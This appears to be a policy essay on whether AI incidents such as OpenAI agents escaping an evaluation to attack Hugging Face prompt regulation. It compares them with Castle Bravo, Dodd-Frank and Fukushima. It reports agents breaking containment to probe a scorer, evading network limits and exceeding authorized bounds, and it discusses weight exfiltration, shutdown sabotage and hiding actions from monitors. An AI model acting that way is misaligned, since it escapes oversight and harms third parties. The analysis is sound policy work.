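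The voters were a small and unusual group. About 266,000 people voted on the measures, and 77% of them favored restrictions, according to figures from the advocacy group More Perfect Union cited in Slade, Stockton and colleagues' *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*. Nearly half of the measures were in Ohio. More than half began with citizens' petitions, so the votes tended to happen where opponents were already organized.

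The movement began before the break-in. In April, after Port Washington, Wisconsin, had approved a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle, its voters decided two to one to require their approval before officials could offer tax incentives to large projects, according to Bisnow. Monterey Park, California, voted on a permanent ban on data centers in early June. An earlier version of Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five local measures for the year, and by November 4 the website counted at least 50. But the campaigns were mostly about the local costs that opponents had already named in polls, and about who decides what a town looks like. An organizer in Florida told Mother Jones (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026) that people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on a door.

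The measures would slow AI development only slightly. Many last as little as 180 days or cover only facilities that use more than 25 megawatts, and state law often protects projects that officials have already approved. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 local bans nationwide had delayed just three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic were also looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would be below the usual 25-megawatt threshold. Statewide or federal measures could slow development more. More Perfect Union counted at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had supported a federal moratorium on data centers, and the new governor of Texas had promised a statewide one.

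These votes suggest that talk of a race with China doesn't always win. President Trump said that communities rejecting data centers would end up "backwards and poor", and technology companies and their allies spent far more than local campaigners did. Voters still restricted data centers, because the drawbacks affected them more directly than the benefits of beating China would. People who want restraint for safety reasons could find allies among these voters, but a company might satisfy many of them by paying everyone's electricity bills, without changing which AI models it trained.

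### Calls for a coordinated slowdown

After the break-in, Altman and the employees who signed the open letter raised the possibility of pacing AI development, and by September the heads of several companies had called for a slowdown. Rocket engineers made no comparable appeal to launch fewer rockets after Sputnik.

In Tan's terms, these people say they would prefer neither side to deploy yet. This counts against his assumption that every competitor expects the others to accelerate. But the appeals are mostly for a coordinated slowdown, and a company risks little by offering to stop if everyone else does. A company in the lead might also benefit from an agreement that kept every company in its current position. These statements suggest that the second row of the table describes how some developers see their situation, but they don't show whether any of them would wait without a guarantee.

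The employees' request for tools to pace development addresses that problem. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while everyone is far from AGI, because a government that can see its rival is years away has time to be careful. He also expects monitoring to make the end of the race more dangerous, because a country that saw its rival about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system of its own, unless it had already been promised a share of the prize.

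## Whether the response would come in time

Even if the public wanted restraint rather than a race, restraint could come too late. This objection to warning shots has two parts: governments act slowly while AI improves quickly, and an incident grave enough to convince most people may require a system so capable that nobody could stop it afterwards. Faster legislation would help only with the first problem.

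### Incidents that convince people too late

A 2024 LessWrong post defined a convincing warning shot as one after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. Its author had asked an AI researcher what would change the researcher's mind, and the researcher said an AI system taking control of a data center. The author thought this would probably be too late. A system able to seize a data center might also be able to copy itself elsewhere, and then cutting the power to one building would not end the danger.

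The author also suspected that a disaster with 100,000 deaths would require a system that could survive and spread outside its developers' control. That seems too strong, because someone could use a much weaker system to help make a pathogen that killed as many people. But people would then have good reason to blame misuse.

People could also pass the point of no return without noticing. If a country's economy and army came to depend so heavily on AI systems that nobody could turn them off, daily life might still be pleasant for years. An incident during those years could convince everyone of the danger too late for them to do anything about it.

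A very capable system might avoid alarming anyone, but weaker ones would probably fail first, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The public would therefore probably get some warning, but the early warnings are likely to be mild and may not convince enough people.

The hope depends on incidents between these extremes, alarming enough to convince people and early enough to be useful. One commenter on the 2024 post imagined developers catching a model copying its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, out of the company's computers and subverting security in a way that only an escape attempt could explain. The incident would demonstrate both impressive abilities and clear misalignment without anyone having to die. The commenter accepted that even this might come too late, and that tamer behavior, such as a model discussing escape plans when prompted, would not be enough.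 The agents that attacked Hugging Face came closer to the commenter's example than that, but they were mostly trying to learn how a scorer worked.

The 2024 definition is also strict. Congress could require independent audits even if most of its members didn't want to stop AI development, just as it tightened drug regulation in 1962 without wanting to stop drug sales. If milder measures would reduce the risk, smaller and earlier incidents could be useful, but this offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks only a complete halt would work.

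### The nuclear test ban

In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged how part of the fuel would react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which had stayed outside the official danger zone. All 23 of its crew fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. Like the Hugging Face break-in, Castle Bravo was a developer's own test that went further than predicted.

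Protest began within weeks. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing on April 2. By August 1955 more than 30 million people in Japan, about a third of the population, had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. American voters were slower to act. Adlai Stevenson proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests during his 1956 presidential campaign and lost badly. Concern in the United States grew over the next few years, as scientists found radioactive strontium from the tests in milk and children's teeth.

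In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated. The voluntary pause ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States did the same two weeks later.

On August 5, 1963, the three governments signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones. This was about nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union to the edge of nuclear war, but nine years and five months after Castle Bravo. The crisis seems to have made both leaders more willing to compromise, though the United States and Britain had already formally proposed a ban of this kind in August 1962. Years of protest had helped keep the negotiations alive, but it is hard to say how much credit the protesters deserve for the treaty.

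Meanwhile, the American stockpile grew from roughly 1,700 warheads in 1954 to 28,000 in 1963. The treaty did little to slow this growth. It dealt mainly with fallout, which was what had frightened the public. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after signing it than before.

The test ban is good evidence that a frightening accident can contribute to an international agreement between bitter rivals, but the agreement came nine years after the accident. The world could survive that wait because nuclear weapons don't launch themselves, and the people in charge of them chose not to launch them. If the danger from AI is that a system will act against its developers' wishes, nobody can count on having nine years to respond.

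### The financial crisis and the Dodd-Frank Act

Domestic law can be faster than a treaty, but it often takes years too. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, during a worldwide financial crisis, and 18 days later Congress passed and President Bush signed a $700 billion rescue program. Congress took much longer to change the rules on bank risk-taking. The Obama administration proposed new rules in June 2009, and the president signed the resulting law, the Dodd-Frank Act, on July 21, 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed.

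Reform took this long even in favorable conditions. Unemployment had reached 10%, the public was furious with the banks, and the president's party had large majorities in both houses of Congress. But the banks lobbied hard, the subject was complicated, and Congress spent much of its time on a health care bill.

Most of the work also remained after the signing. The act required regulators to write nearly 400 rules, and three years later they had finished only about 40% of them. One of the best known, the Volcker rule, restricts banks from trading for their own profit. Banks did not have to comply with it until July 2015, almost seven years after the event that had made it politically possible.

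Congress can act much faster when a law is less ambitious. In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and President Biden signed a gun safety law 32 days later. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, counts it among several big laws that both parties supported after crises, and calls it the first major gun safety law in decades. Its provisions were modest, though, which helped it pass. The more ambitious drug law of 1962 was enacted 87 days after the *Washington Post*'s story, but a bill already existed when the story ran.

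### What a delay costs

A delay matters more if the technology is changing quickly. One measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In 2026 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. If that continued, task length would grow by a factor of 2^(t/4) in t months. The table also shows the growth if each doubling took seven months.

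| Delay | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about 1.7 times | about 1.3 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | about 3.3 times |
| 22 months | about 45 times | about 9 times |

The 1962 law took roughly three months, and Dodd-Frank took 22. Suppose an incident involved a system that could complete tasks that take a person eight hours. On the faster trend, by the time a law that took as long as Dodd-Frank passed, the best systems could complete tasks that take a person about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. Legislators would have designed the law in response to a system that was by then long out of date.

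A system that can do a month's work is not necessarily 20 times as dangerous as one that can do a day's, because the danger also depends on what the system tries to do, what it has access to and how well people supervise it. The growth in task length could also slow down if companies ran short of money or electricity, or speed up if AI did more of the work of developing AI. The formula gives growth of more than a millionfold over a period as long as the wait for the Volcker rule, so it is not a reliable forecast that far ahead.

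An example can show how much the speed of passing a law matters without any forecast of AI progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a convincing incident becomes possible two years before the point of no return, and that one happens at a random moment during that time. A law that took three months to pass would arrive in time unless the incident fell in the last three months, so it would have a 21 in 24 chance, or about 88%. A law that took 22 months would arrive in time only if the incident fell in the first two months, a chance of about 8%. If regulators needed another year after the slower law passed to write the rules, the chance would be zero.

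### What companies did after July 2026

OpenAI admitted on July 21, 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The table shows the number of days from that admission to some of the main responses.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the admission |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | Two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act | 2 |
| August 18 | OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks | 28 |
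| September 3 | OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra | 44 |
| September 28 | The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra | 69 |
| September 29 | President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord | 70 |
| November 16 | California sued OpenAI | 118 |
| December 3 | Congress had still passed no law restricting the development of advanced AI | 135 |

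Companies were the first to restrain themselves. OpenAI paused the training that was preparing its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after another agent had got around network restrictions during training, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. It then dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

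The August pauses were real restraint, and they came sooner than almost any law could have. But they lasted weeks, while the commenter who told Soares that laboratories might slow down voluntarily had in mind a couple of extra years for safety research. OpenAI was releasing a more capable model about six weeks after it admitted responsibility for the break-in.

The pauses are also weak evidence that an incident can mobilize the public. OpenAI had its own records of what the agents had done, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. No vote or protest forced it to act. Fear of lawsuits, regulation or lost customers may have played a part, in which case the public had some indirect influence, but no one outside the company can measure this.

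Restraint is likely to last longer if the law requires it. A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and has a strong reason to if a competitor keeps going. The voluntary halt to nuclear testing lasted nearly three years but collapsed when one government decided to resume. A law would be harder to abandon, and it would also cover companies whose managers had not been frightened by the incident.

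The White House accord of September 29 falls somewhere between the two. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the government can't enforce the promises in court. Two weeks earlier, Trump had called the danger from AI a "hoax", so his position had shifted somewhat in a short time. By then several AI researchers had gone public with their fears, and company leaders had called for a slowdown. They may have done more than the break-in to bring about the accord, although the break-in had given them an example to cite.

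### What the states did

The main state laws on advanced AI predate the incidents of July 2026, so the incidents can't have caused them, though they may affect how strictly officials enforce them. California passed its transparency law for AI developers in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which imposes safety duties on the largest developers, that December. A law can also take a long time to take effect after it is signed. New York's doesn't apply until January 1, 2027, more than a year after the governor signed it.

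Utah came close to passing a law of its own, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, wrote a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with almost 70% of the vote. The bill's failure shows that a president who opposes regulation can slow down the states as well as Congress. All of this happened before the break-in, so it can't show what the incident changed.

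California's lawsuit is a clearer response to the incident. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued on November 16. He relied on existing laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so he didn't have to wait for new legislation. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it operates and give up any profits from the practices he considers risky, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026).

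Bonta attributes the break-in to negligence. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he dismissed "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. He also said the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

A court order could bind OpenAI without the consent of Congress or the president. But it would bind only OpenAI, and an appeal could take years. The outcome is also uncertain, because courts have rarely dealt with AI systems that a company never released. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, argues that ordinary liability law probably can't handle harm from such internal agents, since a company's responsibility for its employees' actions doesn't extend to the actions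 of its AI agents.

New state laws may follow, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress. Most state legislatures had finished their regular sessions by July and would not meet again until January, so their silence in the autumn is weak evidence of what they want. In November Democrats won full control of six more state governments, and many candidates had promised action on data centers and digital surveillance. Promises about advanced AI systems seem to have been less common.

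### Congress before the election

Members of Congress were already writing AI bills before the break-in. In early June, PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) reported that Democrats, under pressure from voters, were proposing a growing number of them. The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill to regulate developers of advanced AI, grew out of a draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published that June. The AI Kill Switch Act followed OpenAI's admission much more directly, but it was still in committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

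The incident gave supporters of older bills a new argument. In September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for a vote on a 2025 bill that would create a federal program to test advanced AI. They wrote that attacks by rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm such agents could do. But Solender connects the burst of activity that month mainly to warnings a week earlier from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. By then seven weeks had passed since OpenAI's admission, so either the incident alone had not been enough to prompt this activity, or people took that long to make political use of it.

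No bill had enough support to pass. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that AI companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The House was about to begin a six-week recess that would last until after the election.

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, asked the Senate to pass his AI bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that avoids a long debate but lets a single senator stop the bill. It would create an emergency shutdown mechanism controlled by the companies themselves. Kennedy thought his proposal was the only one with a chance. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that an AI bill certainly couldn't pass before the midterms and probably couldn't pass in the weeks after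 them. The Senate blocked his bill, as Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*.

### Congress after the election

The Democrats' victory in November improved the prospects for regulation, but the new Congress doesn't meet until January 3, 2027. Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, complained in a letter on November 19 that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked the candidates for majority leader to prepare a plan for their first day (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer, promised to pursue basic safety legislation within 100 days, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). He lost to Schumer on December 1. Even on Van Hollen's timetable, a law would have come almost nine months after OpenAI's admission.

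Democrats also disagree about how to organize the work. Hickenlooper wants a special Senate committee on AI, but the heads of existing committees have their own bills and may not want to give up control. He told the Associated Press that there had been too little progress since Democrats formed an AI working group three years earlier (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

Meanwhile, the bills closest to passing would restrain AI companies less than some others would. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on energy permits that would also protect electricity customers from data center costs, according to Crowell & Moring. Congress may also add limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, says the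 chance that at least a couple of these measures will pass is as high as 65%.

The push for chip limits came from a different shock. In late October the *New York Times* reported that Nvidia's chief executive had a close relationship with a woman whom American officials considered a Chinese intelligence asset. Bills to restrict chip sales already existed, and within about five weeks both parties' leaders in the House supported adding restrictions to the defense bill. That speed suggests that Congress was not simply too slow to respond to the Hugging Face break-in. Restricting chip sales appealed to people who wanted to beat China, whereas the break-in was a reason to limit American companies. Export controls might slow AI development in China, but they would not restrict what OpenAI could train.

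Some Republicans want to pass a broader AI law before they lose the House. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, reports that Obernolte hopes to pass his bill by January 3. The bill would give a federal center for AI standards $100 million a year to develop and test safety rules. But as introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers, such as audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, now proposes to let stricter state laws stand. A federal law passed quickly could therefore restrict AI companies less than one passed later.

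In November, while Congress was still debating the earlier trouble, outages disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN, among others. The administration said the outages were unconnected and that its investigation had found no cyberattack, according to Giella. Schumer demanded a fuller investigation. Nobody has shown that AI caused the outages, but they have added to public worry about AI and to calls for emergency shutdown powers.

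### The prospect of a veto

President Trump can veto any bill the new Congress sends him. Overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses, which means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. With 259 and 56 seats, Democrats would need at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Most bills also need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican senators even if Trump would sign.

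Trump has talked enthusiastically about vetoes. He posted a picture of a red hat with the word "VETO" on election night, and told Fox News that the Democrats were "really not in control" (Lotz, 2026, *The new battle for Congress*). But the White House also says he will work with anyone, and *Trump dubs himself 'Veto Corleone' as Democrats prepare to take power* (Reed, 2026) describes the same mixture of threats and offers in late November. Bernie Sanders, one of the senators who most wants to restrict AI, thinks Trump may be persuadable. "He changes his mind every day," Sanders said (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

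Congress can try to avoid a veto by attaching AI rules to a bill the president needs, as supporters of the chip limits hope to do with the defense bill. A president can also let a bill become law by leaving it unsigned for ten days, which might suit Trump if he disliked a popular measure but didn't want to be seen blocking it. If he did veto a bill, Congress could override him, as it did on the defense bill that became law at the start of 2021. Most Republican voters wanted stricter AI regulation in October, so some Republican members might have a reason to defy him again.

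These routes favor modest laws. The Cato Institute expects the veto to rule out aggressive regulation and leave room only for narrow bills, an outcome it welcomes. Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills in January, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), and some may pass in weakened form. Sanders's proposal goes furthest. It would suspend the development of advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements, and permanently ban superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Without a much worse incident than the one in July, Trump seems unlikely to sign that, and enough Republicans seem unlikely to vote to override him.

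A veto might still help the Democrats, because they could campaign against it in 2028. But the next president doesn't take office until January 20, 2029, thirty months after OpenAI's admission. If task length kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 180-fold by then. The trend may well break sooner, but supporters of a strict law would be relying on that, or on the companies to restrain themselves for two more years.

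## What preparation before an incident changes

People who want a strict law on AI may have to wait for a new president or a worse incident. Some of them argue that the effect of the next incident will depend largely on what they do in the meantime. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect little from warning shots, write in *Will there be warning shots?* that clearer signs of danger would help much more if people started preparing now.

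### Understanding the danger beforehand

Holly Elmore, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that an event works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean. In her view, they must quickly recognize it as something they had expected would confirm the danger, and they must get some idea from it of what to do next.

Her main example is her own reaction to ChatGPT. She knew that many linguists thought a computer would need built-in rules of grammar to use language well. When ChatGPT managed without them, she concluded that developers could probably reproduce much of the rest of human thinking by building larger models. She quit her job in another field and started PauseAI US within months. She says ChatGPT was a warning to her mostly because of the thinking she had done before she saw it.

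To illustrate what happens without this preparation, Elmore imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it decides their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power outage, another a software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some of those still following the story are arguing about end-of-life care.

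Millions of people tried ChatGPT when Elmore did, and most saw a useful or amusing product, which supports her claim that people's reactions depend on what they already believe. Few people will study the subject as closely as she had, but Elmore replies that they don't need to, because someone who accepts that developers should pause by default when they don't understand a danger will know what to ask for after almost any incident.

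However, most American voters already thought AI could threaten humanity before the Hugging Face break-in, and the break-in had little visible effect on the polls. Many of these voters may have lacked an obvious next step, Elmore's third condition, rather than belief in the danger.

She also blames experts for wasting earlier warnings. She says AI safety researchers had agreed that catching a model deceiving its developers about its goals would be a reason to stop. When an experiment at Anthropic found something similar, they argued about whether it was what they had meant, and the public got used to the idea that chatbots lie. She is right that the argument weakened the message. But some of the researchers probably thought the evidence was weak, and they would have misled people by pretending otherwise. Experts could avoid some of these disputes by writing down in advance which results would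 change their minds.

Elmore refuses to hope for a disaster. She thinks doing so is callous, because the whole purpose of her work is to prevent disasters, and that it distracts people from persuading others now. One reader replied that people can instead hope for windows of opportunity, when officials and the public are unusually attentive for whatever reason. Advocates could keep proposals ready, build relationships with officials, and avoid using up their credibility too early. Elmore agreed but insisted that somebody still has to do the slow work of persuasion, because a group that has done none can't expect people to accept its account of an incident.

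The reply removes most of the moral difficulty, since people can prepare for a disaster without wanting one, as fire brigades do. But campaigners with a press release ready may still seem to welcome the disaster, especially to people who already suspect that warnings about AI are a form of publicity.

### Fukushima in Germany, France and Britain

The Fukushima accident helps test whether preparation matters, because governments reacted differently to the same event. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down.

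Germans had been campaigning against nuclear power since the 1970s. The Green Party, which grew partly out of that campaign, entered the federal parliament in 1983 and the government in 1998. In 2002 that government passed a law that banned new nuclear plants and would have closed the last existing one in about 2022. Angela Merkel's government weakened this law in late 2010 by letting the reactors run for an average of 12 more years.

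Merkel suspended the extension three days after the tsunami and announced the next day that the seven oldest reactors would shut down. On March 27 her party lost control of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for almost 58 years, and the Greens went on to lead a state government for the first time. On June 30 the federal parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because of an energy crisis.

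France and Britain kept their nuclear plans. President Sarkozy promised another billion euros for nuclear energy that June. The British government ordered a safety review, then confirmed eight possible sites for new plants.

| Country | Opposed before the accident | Opposed afterwards | Decision in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 64% | 72% | June 30: parliament votes to close all reactors |
| France | 33% | 41% | June 27: the president announces more money for nuclear energy |
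| Britain | 19% | 28% | July 18: members of parliament approve the policy on new plants |

The German and French figures come from a survey by the polling network WIN-Gallup International a few weeks after the accident. It asked people to recall their earlier opinion, which they may have misremembered. The British figures come from Ipsos MORI polls in November 2010 and June 2011, and measure opposition to new plants rather than to nuclear power in general.

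Opposition rose by eight or nine points in all three countries, yet their governments made opposite decisions within three weeks of one another, so the size of the increase doesn't explain the difference. Germany already had a majority against nuclear power, a party that could take votes from the government, and a phase-out that politicians and power companies had been planning around for most of a decade. Merkel's decision largely restored a policy she had recently weakened. In Britain, the main parties had agreed on new reactors before the accident, and opposition had fallen back to about 20% by December.

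France and Germany differed in more than preparation. France got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power and Germany less than a quarter, so closing the plants would have cost France far more. Fallout from Chernobyl had reached Germany in 1986 and left many people there permanently suspicious of nuclear power. The comparison can't separate the effects of these differences from those of the anti-nuclear movement.

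West Germany's response to Chernobyl in 1986 offers a little evidence that preparation matters. Chernobyl was a much worse accident than Fukushima, and West Germany already had a large anti-nuclear movement, but it did not close its reactors. The Greens were then a small opposition party, and no phase-out law existed. That August the Social Democrats, the main opposition party, came out in favor of leaving nuclear power within ten years, and their coalition with the Greens later passed the 2002 phase-out law. Chernobyl therefore helped build the preparation that made a quick response to Fukushima possible. Similarly, an AI incident with no immediate effect on the law could still be useful if it wins over a party that later takes power.

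### Organizations that can grow quickly

On March 12, 2011, the day after the tsunami, about 60,000 Germans formed a human chain from a nuclear plant to Stuttgart. They could do this so quickly because organizers had planned the protest before the accident. Two weeks later, 250,000 people marched in four cities, according to the organizers.

The European campaign against genetically modified crops grew in a similar way. Small groups had opposed genetic engineering since the 1980s. In 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, and the first large shipments of modified soybeans reached Europe. News of Dolly, the cloned sheep, followed in early 1997. Campaigners could cite both the disease and the cloning as reasons to distrust scientists and regulators who tampered with food. From late 1998 until 2004, the European Union approved no new modified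 crops.

Existing groups let a movement absorb newcomers because they already have a mailing list, a protest permit and a list of demands. Some experts on protest consider building organizations before a triggering event the most important organizational factor in a movement's success. But the evidence is partly hindsight, because people who study successful movements rarely count the groups that prepared for decades and never got a trigger, or got one and failed to grow.

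The trigger also doesn't have to be a near miss or a disaster. Rosa Parks's arrest on a bus in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955 was a familiar kind of injustice, but local activists had already discussed a bus boycott, and they printed tens of thousands of leaflets overnight. Campaigners for AI restraint might likewise gain more from the case of a sympathetic victim, such as the teenager whose parents sued OpenAI, than from a technically alarming escape by an AI system. In 2026 the nearest American equivalent to the German movement was the local opposition to data centers, which had organizers and votes but was mostly about electricity and land.

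### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but the text was older. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the draft Lieu posted is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The file also contains a date in June.

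The break-in therefore gave the sponsors a reason for a bill they had already written. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), cites the incident and a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. It also includes praise from the leaders of five advocacy groups.

The posted text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off users and shut it down completely. It would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland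 Security.

The secretary of homeland security could then order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, and the department would check that it had obeyed. An appeal would not suspend the order. Ignoring the order could cost $20 million a day, so a company that earned $500 million a year from its system would lose a year of that revenue in 25 days. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

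Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

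All four have to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. The Hugging Face agents were taking a test. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concludes that the episode would fall entirely outside the law, while TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* says only that it may not qualify for a shutdown order.

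A court would have to decide whether the bill applied to the incident its sponsors used to promote it. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left their controlled environment. Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test, so a government lawyer could argue that the attack took place outside the test even though it began inside. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the phrase covers everything the agents did during the evaluation.

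The requirement that a company offer its system to others creates a second problem, because OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible. Broadband Breakfast describes covered systems as those offered to third parties, but in the text of the rules this condition is part of the definition of a covered company, not a covered system. OpenAI might therefore qualify because of its public models, and the rules might then apply to its unreleased ones. If a court applied the test to each model separately, the rules would not cover an unreleased model. They also would not cover a public model in the year of its release, since it would have earned nothing the year before.

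The Department of Homeland Security could fix the second problem but not the first. The bill requires it to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered system within 90 days. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that officials would also determine which incidents count, but the posted text gives them no explicit power to rewrite the definition of an incident. Congress could fix the first problem by limiting the exclusion to behavior that stays inside the test environment.

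That change would matter most before an attack. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. If the bill had been in force without its exclusion for tests, and OpenAI had recognized this as an incident, it would have had to tell the government by about mid-June, a month before the break-in. After the attack, the deadline would have added little, because OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility within two days of discovering it. An off switch wouldn't have helped during the attack either, because OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible.

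Even an improved version of the bill would not stop companies from developing more capable systems. Moran said AI should keep advancing, and one supporter compared the bill to the brakes that allow cars to go fast. ControlAI, a group that worries about human extinction, called it a step in the right direction but said more was needed. Clem Delangue, whose company was attacked, wanted mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but did not go as far as backing the bill, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* (2026).

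Having a text ready let the sponsors introduce the bill quickly but did not get it out of committee. The bill's prospects may improve in January, when Lieu becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-highest position in the House.

### Reports, investigations and agreed triggers

Legislators could prepare more than a shutdown power. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) sets out a fuller system modeled on those in aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous organisms.

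Before releasing an advanced AI system, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable danger. It might claim, for example, that the system can't help a non-expert attack the power grid. Any later event that weakened one of these claims would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency would coordinate efforts to contain any harm. Afterwards, the agency could examine the system and the developer's documents, then require every relevant developer to improve its safety procedures.

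This definition includes near misses, as the rules for nuclear power do. Ortega describes a nuclear utility that in 2024 had to report that a backup containment structure had been out of order for eight hours, although there was no sign that a reactor would melt down. A rule like this could slow normalization, because a company would have to tell an outsider each time one of its assumptions failed. Under a similar rule, NASA would have had to report the first damaged O-ring in 1981.

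Companies could get around the system by claiming very little. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, but he leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. He limits the proposal to systems the public can use, though he notes that it could in principle cover internal ones. As written, it would also have missed the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

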